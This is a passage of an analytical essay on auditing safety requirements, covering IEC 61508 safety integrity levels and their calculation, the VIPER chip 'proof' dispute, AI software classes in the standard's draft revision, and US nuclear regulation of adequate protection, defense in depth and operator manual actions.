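The IEC published the standard in parts between 1998 and 2000 and revised it in 2010. Process Engineering's *Safety standards* (2002) reported that the standard had replaced the HSE's own guidance on designing safety systems. Ladkin (2008) notes that the HSE uses it to judge whether a company has reduced a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which English law requires. The standard is voluntary, and the law sets no numerical limit for this duty.

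### What the four levels mean

The standard defines safety integrity as the probability that a safety-related system will satisfactorily perform its required functions "under all the stated conditions within a stated period of time" (Johnson, *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*). The probability therefore covers only the stated conditions and period. If nobody listed the combination of a plant fault and fresh catalyst, a failure in that combination would not count against the figure.

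A safety integrity level, or SIL, is one of four grades that specify how much safety integrity a function needs. The standard has one table for functions that a plant uses no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for functions that it uses more often or all the time.

| Level | Used on demand: average probability of failure per demand | Used often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
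|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The two columns match, despite their very different figures, if the plant needs the function once a year. A year has roughly 10,000 hours, so 10⁻⁵ failures per hour is about one failure in ten years. An emergency shutdown that is needed once a year and fails one time in ten also allows one accident every ten years, on average. The 1997 draft gave the continuous figures per year, so the two columns contained identical numbers.

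The IEC also limits how low a failure target users may claim for a single system. In the draft of the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the limit is 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour, which the committee considers the best achievable at present for relatively complex systems. The hourly limit is the same figure that aircraft manufacturers have to show for every catastrophic condition.

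The figures count dangerous failures, so engineers have to decide which failures are dangerous. *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (Redmill, 2000) gives the example of a fire-suppression system. It is obviously dangerous if the system fails to respond to a fire, but it could also hurt people by releasing a smothering agent into an occupied room when there is no fire. Redmill found that most advice on SILs did not mention that a safety system can create hazards of its own.

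### From a tolerable risk to a level

Suppose that the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once in ten years on average. A mechanical relief valve should then open and release the pressure, but it fails one time in 100. The company has decided that it can tolerate a burst vessel no more than twice in 100,000 years. It wants to know how reliable an automatic shutdown it needs:

- 0.1 pressure rises per year × 0.01 = 0.001 bursts per year without the shutdown
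- 0.00002 tolerable bursts per year ÷ 0.001 = 0.02

The shutdown may fail on at most 2 per cent of demands, which puts it in SIL 1. But SIL 1 also includes shutdowns that fail on 8 per cent of demands, and with one of those the vessel would burst four times as often as the company can tolerate. An auditor therefore needs the 2 per cent figure as well as the level.

The tolerable frequency affects the result more than anything else in the calculation, and the standard does not specify it. Wilson and Black explain that risk targets depend on social, legal and policy issues that vary from country to country. A company that tolerated ten times as many bursts could allow the shutdown to fail on 20 per cent of demands, which is too often to qualify for any SIL. Two assessors who agree on every step of the calculation can still reach different answers because they would tolerate different risks.

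British law requires companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Redmill points out that a company sets the SIL when it writes the specification, but can't know what further risk reduction is reasonably practicable until designers have compared the options and their costs. A function can therefore meet its SIL while the company falls short of its legal duty.

### A factor of ten for the operator

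Suppose the vessel also has a high-pressure alarm, and an operator can respond by shutting the feed valve by hand. If the company assumes that the operator succeeds nine times out of ten, the expected frequency of bursts falls from 0.001 to 0.0001 per year. The automatic shutdown may then fail on 0.00002 ÷ 0.0001 = 20 per cent of demands. This is a higher failure rate than even SIL 1 allows, so the company no longer needs a SIL-rated function. It still has to reduce the risk by a factor of five, but an ordinary interlock can do that.

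This kind of calculation is common in layer-of-protection analysis, in which engineers list the independent safeguards against an accident and multiply their failure probabilities. IEC (2010) includes this analysis among its example methods for setting SILs. Practitioners usually credit a trained operator with reducing risk tenfold if the alarm is clear and there is enough time to act. IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard, lets a company claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for a safeguard in its ordinary control system, and this limit applies to the many alarms that run through that system.

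A success rate of nine in ten is low enough to test. By the same calculation as in the sawmill, 29 correct responses in a row would support it with 95 per cent confidence, and a plant could collect those in unannounced drills. The drills would have to resemble the real event, including the other alarms likely to sound at the same time. If operators missed half of the alarms, the vessel in the example would burst once in 10,000 years, five times as often as the company can tolerate.

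The safeguards also have to be independent. If a faulty pressure sensor causes the control system to overfill the vessel, an alarm that uses the same sensor will stay silent. The operator then gets no credit for reducing the risk of that event, however well the drills went.

The IEC accepts that a person can form part of a safety-related system, but its draft third edition states that the standard does not consider human factors requirements for the design in detail. A company that installs a SIL 1 shutdown has to analyse its failures, test it regularly and have someone assess it. If the company relies on an operator instead, it can use a customary figure for the operator's reliability. Because this takes less work, the company has a reason to overestimate that reliability. Wilson and Black discuss a similar temptation with control systems, since a company that claims its control system rarely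 fails may not need a separate protection system. They think such a company should treat the control system as safety-related for its whole life. The same argument applies to the operator, whose training, workload and alarms would then need as much attention as the shutdown.

### Failure rates and test intervals

To check that a shutdown fails on no more than 2 per cent of demands, engineers have to estimate how often it will be broken when it is needed. A valve that normally stays open can get stuck without anyone noticing, which leaves the plant with no working shutdown until maintenance staff test the valve and find the fault.

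Suppose that hidden faults occur at a constant rate of λ per year and that staff test the shutdown every *T* years and repair whatever they find. Right after a test the shutdown works. As the months pass, the probability that it has failed rises in nearly a straight line, and it reaches about λ*T* just before the next test. The average probability of failure on demand is therefore about half of that:

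PFD ≈ λT/2

If the sensor, controller and valve together develop a hidden fault once in 50 years, λ is 0.02. With a test every two years, the average is 0.02 × 2 ÷ 2 = 0.02, which just meets the requirement. With a test every five years, it would be 0.05. The equipment would still be in the SIL 1 range, but the vessel would burst two and a half times as often as the requirement allows. A company can fail the requirement by postponing tests, and an auditor can discover this from the test records.

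A company that needs a higher level may install a second, identical shutdown. If the two fail independently, the average probability that both have failed is (λT)²/3, or about 0.05 per cent with a test every two years, which would be SIL 3. But the same dirt may block both valves, or the same technician may set both sensors wrongly. If one fault in ten disables both shutdowns, the probability rises to about 0.24 per cent, which is only SIL 2, and most of that probability comes from the assumed shared faults.

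The formula also assumes that the tests find every fault and that the manufacturer's failure rate holds in operation, which it often does not.

### Techniques in place of failure rates

The hardware formula does not work for software because it describes faults that appear between tests. A programming mistake is there from the first day, so repeating the same test every two years will give the same result each time.

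IEC 61508 therefore contains tables for each stage of development that rate techniques at each SIL as highly recommended, recommended or not recommended, or give no recommendation either way. For example, formal methods use mathematics to specify a program and reason about it. For writing the software's safety requirements, they have no recommendation at SIL 1, are recommended at SIL 2 and SIL 3, and are highly recommended at SIL 4. Developers may omit a highly recommended technique if they justify the decision. Assessors also have to be more independent as the stakes rise, and Wilson and Black note that the highest levels may require an assessor from outside the company.

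An assessor can check that developers used a technique, or read their reasons for leaving it out. Deciding whether those reasons are good enough takes judgement, so two competent assessors may disagree.

The standard then links the techniques to the target failure rates. Nobody can generally quantify the probability of systematic failures, but the IEC's draft allows a company to claim that the target failure rate "can be considered to be achieved" if it has met all the standard's requirements. As with the presumption of conformity in EU law, following the process counts as reaching the outcome. In the vessel example, failures of the sensor, controller and valve would account for the whole 2 per cent, and the calculation would include nothing for mistakes in the software.

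### Do the techniques deliver the failure rates?

A speaker at a 2017 safety conference called most standards "unverified hypothesis" (EEJournal, 2017). The criticism is fair for IEC 61508. The permitted failure rate falls by a factor of a thousand from SIL 1 to SIL 4, but the IEC bases its requirements for systematic faults on "experience and judgement", which cannot show that the extra techniques make software a thousand times more reliable. Redmill calls the choice of processes for each level a value judgement. The University of Edinburgh lecture *ISO 61508 Development* (2024) describes many of the techniques in the standard's catalogue as outdated.

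Redmill also passes on a warning from Hamilton and Rees. When a customer requires a SIL 3 system and the developers follow the SIL 3 process, they have shown only that they followed the process and produced the evidence appropriate to that level. It is tempting, but wrong, to argue from this that they have built a SIL 3 system.

Defenders can reply that the standard targets the right problem. Wilson and Black write that most control system failures are systematic. The ILO Encyclopaedia cites an HSE analysis of 34 incidents in which 60 per cent of the failures had been "built in" before the safety system entered use. More reliable valves would not have prevented these failures, but better specifications and reviews might have prevented many of them. Redmill, despite his criticisms, accepts that following the process increases confidence in a system. A regulator who waited for proof would have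 had to let companies install computers with no rules on how to program them.

This is a good argument for requiring careful development, but thirty-four incidents are a small sample, and we can't tell from them how many accidents the recommended techniques would have prevented. The chemical reactor incident happened even though the engineers had carried out a hazard analysis. The argument makes it plausible that more rigorous development leads to fewer faults, but it doesn't support the particular failure rates in the table.

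For functions used on demand, developers could often test the lower levels directly. SIL 1 takes 29 successes in a row, the same as the operator's drills, and each higher level takes about ten times as many, which makes about 30,000 for SIL 4. A simulator could easily generate the first few hundred, although engineers would have to show that the simulated demands resemble real ones. Functions that run continuously are much harder to test, because even SIL 1 would take about 34 years of operation without a failure. The case for relying on techniques is therefore strongest at the high levels and in continuous use, where there is little alternative. For a SIL 1 shutdown, an assessor could reasonably ask for both the techniques and the test results. Redmill cites a similar complaint by Lindsay and McDermid, who want criteria for how thoroughly developers checked the product as well as for how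 they made it.

Because a SIL refers to both a failure rate and a process, people may use the term to mean different things. Redmill observes that "this system is SIL 2" could be a guarantee about its failure rate, an estimate of that rate or a description of how developers built it. Suppliers also advertise products such as "a SIL 3 pump", although the level applies to a safety function in a particular plant. Redmill was also told that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3". A British defence standard of the time allowed such combinations under strict conditions, but IEC 61508 did not.

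### VIPER and the word "proved"

In the 1980s, researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for uses in which a mistake could kill people. As MacKenzie explains in *Knowing Machines*, microprocessors are too complex to test exhaustively, so a tested chip may still contain an undetected design error. The laboratory set out to specify mathematically how VIPER should behave and to prove formally that the detailed design met that specification, offering customers a stronger assurance than a good development process.

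The designers described the chip at several levels of detail, from the effect of each instruction down to the individual logic gates. A complete proof would have connected each description to the next. Avra Cohn at the University of Cambridge worked on the upper levels with the help of a computer, and researchers proved some of the connections, but nobody completed the proof. Cohn's *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* uses the project to examine the limits of formal proof. Even a complete proof would have shown only that one description of the chip agreed with another, not that the factory made the chip correctly or that the top-level description was what a customer needed.

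The Ministry and its commercial licensee, Charter Technologies, nevertheless promoted VIPER by citing its proof. In 1990 the chip's first commercial user, the Australian company Teknis, threatened both with legal action for alleged misrepresentation, according to a press report that Randell (1990) circulated in *User Threatens Court Action over MoD Chip*. Teknis was using the chip in a control system for railway signals and crossings. Charter then sued the Ministry, but went into liquidation before the case came to trial. In June 1991 a member of Parliament asked about the Ministry's announcements on VIPER's reliability, and the minister had "nothing to add" (Hansard, 1991).

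No judge therefore had to decide what "proved" meant. MacKenzie, a sociologist who returned to the affair in the book *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), was interested in this question because people who work with proofs mean different things by the word. To a logician, a formal proof is a series of steps, each of which follows from a fixed rule. Many mathematicians and engineers would also accept a rigorous argument that leaves out routine steps. A railway company might take "proved" to mean that the chip had no design faults. The sellers could have prevented much of the dispute by stating which descriptions of the chip the proof connected, which connections were missing and how anyone could check the rest.

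### The third edition and AI

According to the IEC, the third edition of the software part clarifies the requirements for formal methods at every stage of development and refers to a separate specification on them. It also distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function requires and the "systematic capability" that developers have achieved, a distinction that people missed when they made the false argument about SIL 3. Voting on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC (2026) still listed it as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

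The draft of the new edition also addresses AI software, which it divides into three classes. It applies directly to class I software, which engineers can develop under the existing safety standards. Class II software needs additional methods, so the draft applies to it only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on AI and functional safety. The draft does not apply to class III software, for which nobody has yet identified sufficient methods. A company may still assign a SIL to the hardware that runs software of any class, so a buyer could see "SIL 2" on a computer whose AI software has no rating.

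The specification was also unfinished in 2026. Its third part, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed in April, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. An earlier technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI inside a safety function, AI that helps engineers design one, and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. The last arrangement fits IEC 61508 best. If AI controls a robot's movements, a separate, much simpler device can cut the power whenever someone enters the robot's work area, and engineers can calculate a SIL for that device without knowing how often the AI makes mistakes. The arrangement works only if the simple device can recognise the danger.

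The committee also clarified the scope for human factors, but the new edition's requirements on them apply only to the hazard and risk analysis. For everything else, it refers companies to outside guidance.

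## Nuclear regulation: a number for "safe enough", no settled definition of "defense in depth"

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's nuclear power plants. Federal law requires it to ensure that each plant gives the public "adequate protection". The NRC's own safety philosophy also calls for "defense in depth", which roughly means several layers of safeguards, so that people stay safe if one fails. An inspector cannot check a plant against either term as it stands. In 1986 the NRC published numerical goals for how safe a plant should be, and engineers can compare a plant's calculated risk with them. The NRC has no such number for defense in depth, and in 2016 its commissioners decided against a formal definition.

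### Why "adequate protection" has no definition

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the government may license a reactor only if it finds that the reactor will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". No commercial reactor was running in the United States at the time, so Congress had little basis for specifying what would be adequate. It left that to the regulator, which was the Atomic Energy Commission until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replaced it in 1975. The NRC presumes that a plant that complies with its regulations provides adequate protection, unless new information shows otherwise.

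The phrase "adequate protection" matters most when the NRC wants changes at plants already running. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC may not consider costs when it decides what adequate protection requires. If the NRC wants more safety than that, its own rules require a substantial improvement that justifies the cost. A company can therefore object to the cost only when a measure goes beyond adequate protection, and the NRC has never defined what that level is. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, complained about the missing definition, but in 1989 the same court let the NRC decide case by case.

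Requirements that address similar dangers can fall into different categories. An older NRC rule covers plants that lose all their alternating-current power. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, in which a tsunami cut off the power to a Japanese plant and three reactors melted down, the NRC ordered companies to prepare equipment and strategies for extreme external events, including long power cuts. Satorius, in *NRC Staff Recommendation for the Disposition of Recommendation 1*, lists the older rule as a safety enhancement that had to justify its cost, and the later order as adequate protection.

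The industry seems to have accepted this. Pietrangelo (2014) presented *NTTF Recommendation 1 Industry Perspective* to the commissioners on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, and said of both adequate protection and defense in depth, "It's what the Commission says it is".

### The 1986 safety goals

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the NRC came under pressure to say how safe is safe enough. It answered in a 1986 policy statement that compared the risk from a nuclear plant with the risks people already run. For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 per cent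 of the cancer risk from all other causes. With the death rates of the time, this gave:

- Accidents: 5 in 10,000 per year × 0.001 = 5 in 10 million per year
- Cancer: 2 in 1,000 per year × 0.001 = 2 in a million per year

The 0.1 per cent figure reflects a judgement that people would hardly notice so small an addition to their risks. To check a plant against it directly, engineers would have to model the weather, the spread of radioactive material and the evacuation. They usually stop at an earlier step and calculate the core damage frequency, which is how often they expect the reactor's fuel to overheat and suffer severe damage. The customary goal is no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. A second goal limits large releases of radioactive material before people nearby can get away to once in 100,000 years.

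These substitutes work if a plant that meets them also meets the original goals. Suppose that a large early release would kill 3 per cent of the people within a mile. A plant with one such release in 100,000 years would expose each person within that mile to a risk of 0.00001 × 0.03 = 3 in 10 million per year, which is within the goal. A plant with the same release frequency but slower evacuation, where 10 per cent would die, would not meet the goal.

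Engineers calculate the core damage frequency with a probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the failure rates of equipment and people much as an aircraft manufacturer's fault tree does. Operating experience provides only a weak check on the result. Under the zero-failure formula used earlier for aircraft, supporting the goal with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, or 300 years for a fleet of 100 reactors. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have had severe meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That rate, about one per 4,000 reactor-years, is two and a half times the goal, although most of the experience comes from plants the NRC does not regulate.

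The goals also leave out much of the harm an accident does, so a plant could meet both 0.1 per cent goals and still have an accident that makes a region uninhabitable. Radiation from the Fukushima accident killed nobody promptly, but the accident forced well over 100,000 people from their homes. In the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2014), Allison Macfarlane, then the agency's chairman, argued for considering an accident's potentially large financial, ecological and social effects as well as radiation doses.

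### Why the goals are not legal limits

The NRC put the goals in a policy statement, which does not bind companies as a regulation does. It meant them mainly for judging whether its regulations as a whole were strict enough, partly because risk assessments are too uncertain to decide whether a particular plant may operate. A calculated core damage frequency of once in 5,000 years does not by itself mean that a plant has broken the law, and easily meeting the goal does not excuse a violation. Adequate protection is the legal minimum, whereas the goals describe a level of safety the NRC would like plants to reach.

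The numbers still influence decisions. Under the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, a company that wants to change its plant calculates how much the change would raise the core damage frequency. The NRC will normally consider an increase of less than one in a million per year. It will consider an increase of up to one in 100,000 per year if the plant's total stays below one in 10,000 per year, and it normally rejects anything larger. Two reviewers who accept the same risk assessment should reach the same verdict.

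The guide also requires the change to preserve defense in depth. Its 2011 version lists seven signs of this, including "a reasonable balance" between preventing core damage, keeping the containment building intact and limiting the consequences of a release. A company can meet the numerical criterion and still have to persuade the NRC that the balance is reasonable.

### Defense in depth from 1957 to 1999

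Defense in depth began as a military idea: an army with several defensive lines can delay an attacker who breaks through one. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner et al., 2016), an NRC report, traces how nuclear regulators adopted it. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission described "lines of defense" in a letter to Congress. WASH-740, its 1957 study of major reactor accidents, assumed the public would be in no danger unless an accident breached two further lines of defense. Later documents kept the idea but differed on what the lines were.

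| Year | Source | What provides the defense |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | WASH-740 | The reactor vessel and the container around it |
| 1967 | Paper by a senior regulator for Congress | High-quality design, construction and operation; systems that prevent accidents; systems that limit their consequences |
| 1979 | Report on Three Mile Island | Four physical barriers (the fuel, its metal cladding, the cooling system and the containment building), plus diverse and redundant safety systems |
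| 1983 | Glossary in an NRC report | Quality assurance, backup systems and safety features, plus thinly populated sites and emergency measures |
| 2003 | Decision on the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio | Conservative codes, safety margins, high quality, redundancy, a containment structure and emergency plans |

Some of these are physical objects, some are systems and others are ways of working. An inspector could check whether a plant has a containment building, but would find it harder to judge whether "high quality" makes up for a weaker building.

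In 1999 the NRC's commissioners approved a white paper that defined defense in depth. Under this definition, successive compensatory measures prevent accidents or reduce the damage, and safety does not depend wholly on any single element of a plant's design, construction, maintenance or operation. The part about single elements resembles the ban on catastrophic single failures in aircraft, and assessors can partly check it by asking what happens if a given element fails. The paper does not specify how many measures a plant needs or how good they must be.

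Even this definition did not end the confusion. Drouin and colleagues compare the NRC's 2014 strategic plan, which again refers to successive compensatory measures, with the glossary on the NRC's website, which requires "multiple independent and redundant layers". They ask whether redundant equipment within one system counts as several layers, or whether each layer has to be a separate system. Depending on the answer, a plant with two identical emergency pumps could have two layers or one.

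### Is defense in depth a structure or a remedy for uncertainty?

Part of the disagreement was about what the layers are for. In a 1999 conference paper summarised by Drouin and colleagues, Sorensen and others distinguished a structuralist view from a rationalist one. Structuralists hold that regulations and plant designs should always contain several layers. Rationalists hold that the layers compensate for what engineers do not know, so a plant needs more of them where the risk assessment is uncertain and fewer where it is reliable.

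One hypothetical reactor suffers core damage once in 10,000 years and has a containment building that holds 99 times out of 100. Another has no containment building, but its designers calculate that core damage will occur only once in a million years. Both should release radioactive material once in a million years. A structuralist would reject the reactor without a containment building, while a rationalist would first ask how far to trust the calculation.

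In this example the rationalist should usually reject it too. Nobody can confirm a rate of one in a million years from experience, while the other design depends on two less extreme claims, one of which engineers can partly check by testing the building for leaks. That advantage disappears if the accident that damages the core also breaks the building. The two views lead to different decisions when there is good evidence for a reactor's low figure, because the rationalist would then be willing to give up a layer.

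At a meeting in 2000, Thomas Kress, a member of the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, complained that defense in depth had no precise risk-based definition and no criteria that would limit it. He proposed dividing the required reduction in risk between prevention and mitigation, and setting acceptance criteria that included the uncertainties. Experts would estimate any uncertainty that the risk assessment could not quantify. His proposal would have made the arithmetic auditable, but two panels of experts could still have disagreed about the estimates.

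### Twenty-four minutes at Indian Point

The missing criteria mattered in a dispute over fire protection at Indian Point, a nuclear plant about 25 miles north of New York City. If a fire destroys the cables to both sets of shutdown equipment, operators may be unable to shut the reactor down safely. NRC regulations therefore require companies to separate or protect the cables. One permitted method combines fire detectors and automatic extinguishing equipment with a fire barrier that lasts an hour, which a laboratory can test in a furnace.

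In 2005, tests showed that a cable wrap at Indian Point did not last that long. The plant's owner, Entergy, asked for an exemption, and in 2007 the NRC agreed to accept 24 minutes in one area and 30 minutes in another. It reasoned that these areas contained little that could burn, and that the plant had other ways to detect and fight a fire. The same regulations apply defense in depth to fires, which aims to prevent them, detect and extinguish them, and protect the equipment needed for shutdown. In effect, the NRC let strength in the first two make up for weakness in the third.

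The argument may well have been sound, since an hour is a general figure and a small fire may burn out sooner. But the regulations contained no rule for how much the other layers could compensate, so even if 24 minutes was enough, an assessor had no way to tell whether 15 would have been. The exemption replaced the one-hour acceptance criterion with a judgement about one plant.

Richard Brodsky, a New York state legislator, challenged the exemption in court with several advocacy groups. An appeals court dismissed the first case in 2009 because the challengers had filed in the wrong court, and a lower court then ruled for the NRC. In January 2013 the appeals court partly reversed that ruling because the NRC had not explained why it gave the public no chance to comment, but it rejected the challengers' other objections. The NRC then invited comments and kept the exemption, and the courts upheld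 its decision, with the final ruling in 2016. The judges examined whether the NRC had followed the right procedure and given adequate reasons, but they deferred to the agency's expertise on whether 24 minutes was safe.

### The proposal after Fukushima

A few months after the Fukushima accident, an NRC task force described the agency's requirements for extreme accidents as a "patchwork" and recommended a coherent framework that balanced defense in depth with risk calculations. Another task force, led by Commissioner George Apostolakis, reported in 2012 that defense in depth had been used for decades without a clear definition of what was adequate or guidance on how much was enough.

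In December 2013 the NRC's staff proposed a policy statement that would define defense in depth and set out its objective and principles. Guidance would then describe the levels of defense and give decision criteria. Satorius, the agency's executive director, expected the work to take three to four years and acknowledged that the criteria might not be definitive in every case. The criteria could help with decisions such as whether reactors should have filters on the vents that relieve pressure in the containment building. The staff had recommended filters in 2012, partly because filters would add to defense in depth, even though the numbers alone did not justify the cost. The commissioners did not order companies to install them.

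The commissioners voted on the policy statement in early 2014. William Ostendorff supported the proposal. Macfarlane and Apostolakis also wanted the commissioners to set expectations, but as part of a wider reform of how the NRC manages risk. Kristine Svinicki opposed the proposal. After reading the staff's history of "defense in depth" in one sitting, she found "a tremendous coherency" in it and argued that the lack of one regimented approach gave the NRC useful flexibility. She asked the staff to publish the history more widely. This led to the 2016 report in which Drouin and colleagues state that the NRC had not defined or used the term consistently.

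In May 2014 the commissioners closed the task force's recommendation and told the staff to reconsider the idea within the wider reform. By the end of 2015 the staff had changed its mind. McCree (2015), in *Recommendations on Issues Related to Implementation of a Risk Management Regulatory Framework*, advised against a definition and criteria because they would take 6.3 staff-years and the benefits were uncertain. Drouin, of the NRC's research office, formally dissented and estimated that the work would take 1 to 1.5 staff-years for the whole agency, not just for reactors. All three members of the public who commented on this point wanted criteria, but two insisted that the criteria take account of calculated risk.

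The NRC's lawyers also favoured criteria, which they expected to make decisions faster and more consistent and to strengthen the agency's position in court. They thought the staff had overstated the cost, since the various descriptions of defense in depth had so much in common. Svinicki had used the same observation to argue that a definition was unnecessary. The lawyers' conclusion is more convincing, because agreement on the main ideas makes a definition easier to write, but companies cannot infer from that agreement how much defense they need.

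In March 2016 the commissioners decided that the staff should not develop a formal agency-wide definition of defense in depth or criteria for its adequacy. The staff instead added explanations to Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC (2018) reissued so that people would interpret defense in depth consistently. NEI objected that calling the draft's seven items "factors" might be too prescriptive and suggested "considerations". The NRC agreed in its published replies to change the label.

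### The case for leaving a term open

The best argument for leaving a term open is that nobody can foresee every design or accident. If Congress had defined adequate protection in 1954, it would not have known about the dangers that early regulators underestimated and that Three Mile Island and Fukushima later revealed. A definition of defense in depth based on the four barriers of 1979 would fit badly with a molten-salt reactor, whose fuel may be a liquid with no metal cladding. Core damage frequency also needs a new meaning when the fuel is liquid during normal operation.

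Companies can also meet a definition without making anything safer. A company that must show three layers of protection can label any three things as layers, just as a manufacturer can reach the required probability by leaving important failures out of the calculation. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, suggests that the effort to define defense in depth may even have detracted from improving safety.

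But an open term gives neither the company nor the public a way to show that the regulator is wrong. The NRC can demand more safeguards or accept weaker ones without stating the most it will require or the least it will accept. It could also keep the general term flexible while defining what it requires in particular cases. When companies began to replace analogue reactor controls with digital ones, the NRC worried that redundant channels running the same software could all fail together. The commissioners approved four principles that, among other things, require an applicant to analyse such shared failures and provide a different means of performing any safety function they could disable. An assessor can check whether that other means exists. The NRC could have written similar criteria for fire barriers without defining defense in depth for every reactor.

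For new designs, the industry has turned to a process requirement. A guideline by NEI (2019) explains how to decide whether a reactor not cooled by ordinary water has adequate defense in depth. The designer examines the layers that protect against each type of accident, and a panel of experts judges whether those layers are enough. The NRC endorsed this method in 2020. An auditor can confirm that the panel met, considered the right questions and recorded its reasons, but a different panel might decide differently.

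### Executive Order 14300 and the Part 53 rule

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which accused the NRC of trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks without enough regard for the drawbacks of such caution. The order told the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months, decide on new reactor applications by fixed deadlines and, where feasible, adopt definite thresholds based on data, so that safety assessments would focus on credible risks. It also told the agency to reconsider the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable". A fixed dose limit would be easier to audit than that phrase, but it would give companies no reason to reduce doses further once they met it.

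The order defines neither adequate protection nor defense in depth, and a president cannot amend the Atomic Energy Act by executive order. But the commissioners decide what adequate protection means, so they can require less of companies without a change to the statute. In June 2025 the president dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson. Leaving the term undefined allows a regulator to respond to new knowledge, but it also means the required level of safety can change when the commissioners do.

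In 2019 Congress asked the NRC for a licensing framework that would suit any type of reactor. The NRC's response, known as Part 53, is an alternative to the older licensing rules. An early staff draft would have made the two 0.1 per cent goals legal requirements. The version the NRC proposed in October 2024 instead let applicants suggest their own measures of overall risk, with targets that the NRC would have to approve. It also required defense in depth, to compensate for uncertainty, and barred designers from relying exclusively on any single design feature, human action or procedure. An assessor can check for such reliance, but the amount of defense in depth had only to be "appropriate", a word on NASA's list of unverifiable terms.

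## Nuclear operators: proving that a person can act in time

At Indian Point, the NRC accepted a fire barrier weaker than its rules required. At many other plants, companies had no adequate barrier around some of their cables and planned to send out operators to work the equipment by hand if a fire destroyed the wiring. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852), the NRC's 2007 guide for its own reviewers, explains what evidence would show that those operators could act in time. Reviewers compare a crew's measured time with a deadline, whereas Boeing assumed a response time for its pilots. This makes the guide the closest engineering precedent for an audit of human oversight.

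### Browns Ferry and the cable rules

In March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall. A draught pulled the flame into the flammable seal, and the fire burned for seven hours. It destroyed more than 1,600 cables, over 600 of them related to safety, according to the anti-nuclear group NIRS's *Comments of Nuclear Information and Resource Service on Fire Protection Program* (2005), submitted to the NRC during a later dispute. The plant had backup safety equipment, but its cables ran too close to those of the main equipment, so one fire could disable both. Operators kept the reactors cool by switching to other equipment, working some of it by hand and rigging temporary wiring.

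Although improvisation had saved the plant, the NRC's investigators did not recommend relying on it. They wanted better physical protection, and in 1980 the NRC gave companies three ways to protect duplicate sets of cables in the same area of a plant:

- a barrier between them that withstands fire for three hours
- a one-hour barrier, with fire detectors and automatic extinguishing equipment
- a gap of more than 20 feet with nothing combustible in it, also with detectors and automatic extinguishing equipment

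The NRC specified the protection because nobody could predict how a particular fire would start and spread. A company that could not comply had to ask for an exemption, and the NRC granted many.

In the early 1990s, the NRC learned that Thermo-Lag, a barrier material in use at many plants, would not last as long as the rules required. It told companies to upgrade the material, replace it or comply in some other way. Several years later, its inspectors found that some companies were instead relying on what the NRC calls operator manual actions, in which someone outside the main control room opens a valve, pulls a fuse or throws a switch. The NRC had not approved many of these actions. According to NIRS, one plant, Shearon Harris in North Carolina, had more than 100 unapproved actions.

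A fire barrier keeps the cables working, so operators can still shut down the reactor from the control room. With a manual action, the company accepts that a fire may destroy the cables and relies on a person to compensate for their loss.

### The rule the NRC proposed and withdrew

In 2002 the NRC told the industry that unapproved manual actions broke the rules. At a meeting that June, a representative of NEI, the industry's trade association, replied that companies used such actions widely because they believed that past practice and NRC guidance allowed them. They had done so even before the problems with Thermo-Lag.

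In March 2003 the NRC gave its inspectors criteria for judging how serious these violations were. An unapproved action that met the criteria was still a violation, but the NRC considered it to have little or no safety significance. That November, the agency published draft criteria for a policy of not penalising such violations while it wrote a new rule.

In March 2005, the NRC proposed a rule, *Fire Protection Program* (2005), that would have made manual actions a fourth way to comply, provided that the area had fire detectors and automatic extinguishing equipment and that the company could show the actions were feasible and reliable. The NRC argued that common criteria would be more efficient and consistent than deciding many exemption requests one by one. NIRS saw this as giving in to the industry, and quoted an NRC employee who complained that companies had held a "threat of '1000 exemptions'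 over our heads".

The rule never took effect. According to the NRC's *Related Documents About Post-Fire Operator Manual Actions*, in January 2006 the staff recommended withdrawing it, the commissioners agreed in February, and the agency announced the withdrawal in March. Companies had indicated they would submit about as many exemption requests with the rule as without it, which defeated one of its main purposes. The NRC later stressed that it had not lost confidence in the criteria. It expected many exemption requests, and in October 2007 it published similar criteria in NUREG-1852 to help its staff review those requests.

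The guide is not legally binding, and meeting its criteria does not by itself satisfy the fire regulations. A company still needs an exemption to replace a required form of protection with a manual action. The NRC also considers the plant's other defences, such as detectors and sprinklers.

### Feasible and reliable actions

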